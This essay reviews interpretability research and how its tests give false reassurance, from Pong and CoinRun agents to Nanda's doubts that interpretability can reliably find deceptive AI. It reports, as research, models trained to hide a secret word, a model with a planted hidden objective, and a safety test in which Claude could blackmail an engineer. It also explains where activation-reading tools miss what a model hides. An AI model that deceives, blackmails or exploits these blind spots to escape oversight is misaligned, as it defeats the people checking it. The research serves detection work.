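In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argues that most AI safety research suffers from the streetlight effect. He attributes this mainly to selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a judge, and produces some small results. He feels he is making progress and funders can see what they paid for, so he stays. Over time, this leaves most of the field working on easy problems, whether or not they are the right ones.

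Wentworth thinks that individual researchers also flinch from the hard part of a problem. They glimpse it, see no way to begin, and turn back to an easier version. They justify the choice afterwards, for example by saying that near-term AI systems will solve the rest.

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), by a blogger called plex, makes a similar criticism of interpretability in particular. The space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, and plex notes that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. On this view, interpretability is popular because AI companies can use it to find inefficiencies in their models and build stronger ones. One commenter agreed that the field was searching under the light, since interpretability is visible, difficult work that everyone accepts as progress. Others gave more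 ordinary explanations, such as that it trains people for normal machine learning jobs.

These complaints apply to research on language models at least as much as to research on small agents. The complaint about commercial motives applies more to language models, because explaining a maze agent doesn't improve any company's product. Small networks are also not always easier to study, as ARC's long struggle to explain a 432-parameter model in AlgZoo shows. The streetlight charge therefore gives no reason to prefer either side of this dispute.

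The charge is also hard to prove. Wentworth assumes it because he thinks a proper argument would take hundreds of pages, and he concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones. A later reviewer of his essay replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensibly prioritizing tractable problems. The same reviewer cited a comment by Leo Gao that most work in many fields is poor, and a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful. The selection story fits a healthy field as well as a sick one, since Alice would leave and Bob would stay in both.

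### When the light is useful

Working where the light is good makes sense if the result narrows the search elsewhere. A man who lost his keys in a dark park won't find them on the pavement under the streetlight, but he could drop a spare key there to test his metal detector before using it in the park.

How much a researcher learns when a method passes a test depends on how often a bad method would pass. Suppose a new interpretability method has a 30% chance of working on frontier models. Methods that work there pass a certain test on small agents 90% of the time, and methods that don't work there pass it 80% of the time. Passing raises the chance from 30% to only about 33%. If bad methods passed just 20% of the time, passing would raise it to about 66%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a researcher should ask how often a useless method would pass before running a test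 on either small agents or frontier models.

A method's failure on a small agent can also mislead researchers. Generating images to activate chosen neurons had worked well on large image classifiers but produced only clouds of colour on the CoinRun agent. Someone who had tried the method on CoinRun first might have abandoned it.

### A Pong agent that followed its opponent

The best small example of false reassurance comes from Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and the first player to 21 points wins. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary networks to play it from the screen. The agents won by an average of 16.4 points on the current version of the game and 20.9 on an older one, against 14.6 for a human player. Importance maps, a kind of saliency map, marked the ball and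 both paddles. A good player would watch all three, so the agents seemed to play well for sensible reasons.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible while leaving it in play, and the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The cause was that the program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, a detail nobody seems to have noticed before. Over 100,000 frames, the correlation between the vertical positions of the paddle and ball was 99.6%, so an agent could place its own paddle by looking at the opponent's. The ball is a less reliable guide because it flickers on the screen.

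The researchers had found the shortcut with a second kind of agent, built to make its decisions readable. It takes a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses a move with a decision tree. In one position, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The readable agent had learned the same shortcut as the others and failed in the same way when the opponent disappeared. But people could see the shortcut and correct it by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The agent then played well whether or not the opponent's paddle was visible.

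Making the paddle invisible also shows the network an image unlike those in its training, which may cause some of the collapse. Another test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it once it has returned the ball, which ought to make it easier to beat. Its position then gives no clue to where the ball is going. Delfosse and colleagues plot the scores from this test without discussing them separately, and treat both tests as evidence against the importance maps.

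The maps had correctly marked the opponent's paddle, which did affect the agents' moves. The mistake was to assume that the paddle mattered because the agents were trying to hit the ball past it. Atrey and colleagues had warned about this kind of inference five years earlier. In Pong, the assumption was consistent with the maps and the high scores, and only changing the game showed that it was wrong.

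### How a good explanation misleads

A true explanation can also mislead people if it covers only part of the network. Hilton's team knew a good deal about how its CoinRun agent detected coins and walls, but did not discover that the agent would run past a coin that had been moved. The team's explanation was mostly right, but it did not cover the part of the network that contained the agent's goal, and its detail made that omission easy to forget.

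Redundancy causes a different error. A developer might find and disable a mechanism behind some bad behaviour, see the behaviour become rarer, and conclude that the model is now safe. But a language model might have a second route to the same behaviour, just as the CoinRun agent still avoided most buzzsaws after its known buzzsaw detector was gone. An experiment by Delfosse and colleagues suggests that further training can also restore what someone has removed. They trained agents without the ready-made relations between objects. Agents that chose moves with a decision tree did worse in six of nine games, but agents that used a neural network did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can learn to calculate a distance from two positions.

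Researchers may also pick networks or cases that suit their method. Hilton's team used a design that was easier to interpret, Jenner and colleagues kept 2.5% of their chess puzzles, and Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple. All of them had good reasons and reported what they did. But a method's success on chosen cases is a poor guide to how well it will work for a developer deciding whether to release a model, who has to examine that model even if it suits the method badly.

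### Nanda on reliability

None of these errors depends on a network being small. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda applied the same doubts to frontier models and to his own earlier view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. That view is appealing because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but should find it much harder to fake its internal computation.

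Nanda now thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Networks spread concepts over many neurons, and the tools for separating them make errors. Researchers have no independently known right answer to check the results against. Models seem to contain some clean structure, but also a long tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits. He guesses that deception belongs to the clean structure, but he isn't sure. A capable model might even learn to arrange its computation so that the tools miss it. Later that year, according to Wiblin, he thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

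His most important point for false reassurance is that it's very hard to prove a negative. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw with probability p, and a method finds such flaws with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the remaining probability of a flaw is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If a method that detects 90% of such flaws finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the method detects only 30% of them, the chance falls only to about 15%. Nobody knows the detection rate for the flaws that matter most, because nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models to measure it on. Nanda is therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't.

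A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations covered no more than about 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they were meant to explain. Nanda added that the 99.9% might still include many rules that make sense separately but do something unexpected together. A third commenter, with experience in neuroscience, worried most that people would become convinced their methods catch everything and make decisions on that basis.

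Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, as one imperfect safeguard among several. Even an inaccurate method is useful if it catches some failures that the other safeguards miss. Developers who use it this way need to know how often each safeguard fails.

### Tools that put activations into words

That question is pressing for the tools that translate activations into text, because their output is so easy to read. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. Researchers instead judge a natural language autoencoder by how well it rebuilds the activation from its own description:

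score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect copy scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a good score doesn't guarantee true descriptions. An autoencoder normally starts training by learning to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a text. The researchers instead told Claude to make its guesses false. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, almost as high as a normal one's 0.70, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible given the text. Even the normal one made few plausible statements, and their share fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

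The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. Training did remove some errors. When every initial guess ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the autoencoder soon dropped the demand, presumably because a sentence that never changes wastes space.

These experiments used a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does better: 64% of its claims about a text's theme are plausible, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Yet it scores 0.61, lower than both of the small autoencoders, so ranking the three by score would put the most truthful one last.

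Some of the measured errors may come from the evaluation itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined cases where a judge gave a model's explanation of a feature the lowest score. The explaining model was clearly at fault in about 27% of them. Poor reference labels accounted for 43.5%, and the rest came from mistakes by the judge or features too rare to describe well.

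An interpretability tool can mislead researchers by omission as much as by a false statement. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The autoencoder missed some of these cases, mainly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even its descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention that suspicion.

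In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training had created a blind spot in activation oracles. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then tried to recover the word by questioning the oracles. An oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and only 35% for an oracle trained on the secretive model itself. A probe could still read the word from that last oracle's own activations, so the information was present. For models trained to refuse all questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the gaps were smaller. A developer who trained an oracle on its own model to specialize it could therefore end up with one that misses what the model is hiding.

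Asking an oracle to rate its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on a similar game, with accuracy ranging from 17% to 65%. In one example, an oracle gave a right answer and a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 100% both times. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came back worked much better. In the same example, this method gave a confidence of 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

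Such a tool also has to work better than talking to the model. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced the method, includes an informal trial in which Qwen3-8B gave 14 details about a film and got three wrong. The oracle marked three details as doubtful, two of which were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions about its answers worked about as well.

### Safeguards for both sides

The simplest protection against false reassurance is to test whether an explanation predicts behavior in cases that played no part in building it. In Pong, a researcher who thinks the agent tracks the ball could predict what the agent will do when the ball moves one way and the opponent's paddle moves the other. She can create thousands of such positions and score her predictions.

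Doing this with a language model takes more ingenuity, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar. They predicted that their autoencoder would detect more suspicion of testing in tests than in ordinary use, and less when they rewrote the tests to look realistic. Both predictions were broadly right. The autoencoder flagged 4% of a set of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 tests. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. They consider the measure good for comparing tests, but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

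The researchers also checked particular explanations by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. They then looked for a cause in the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. Because they treated the descriptions as leads, a false one would have wasted some of their time but would not have convinced them.

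Blinded tests measure how often people are fooled, and they take few resources to run on small agents. An experimenter could train fifty Pong agents against the normal opponent and fifty against one that moves at random, then ask colleagues to sort the agents by training opponent using only the explanations. For language models, the blinded audits of planted flaws measure the same thing but take more resources. These audits should include harmless models so that they also measure false alarms.

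The blinding has to cover the tool's settings too, because an auditor facing an unknown flaw would not know which layer of the model to choose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents an autoencoder to investigate the model with the hidden objective. The agents could find the objective without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the researchers had trained the autoencoder on a layer where colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model errors. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's individual habits but never the idea that connected them. Similarly, one of the oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested was right 41% of the time at the best layer and 6% at another.

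Researchers on both sides can also report how much they have not explained, preferably as a share of behaviour. Hilton's team set a good example by comparing its edited agent with one that could not see buzzsaws, which showed how much the edit had missed. Nobody can make a language model blind to the idea of deception, so the nearest substitute is to plant many known facts or flaws in the model by different methods and publish the share that the tool missed, along with every layer and prompt the researchers tried.
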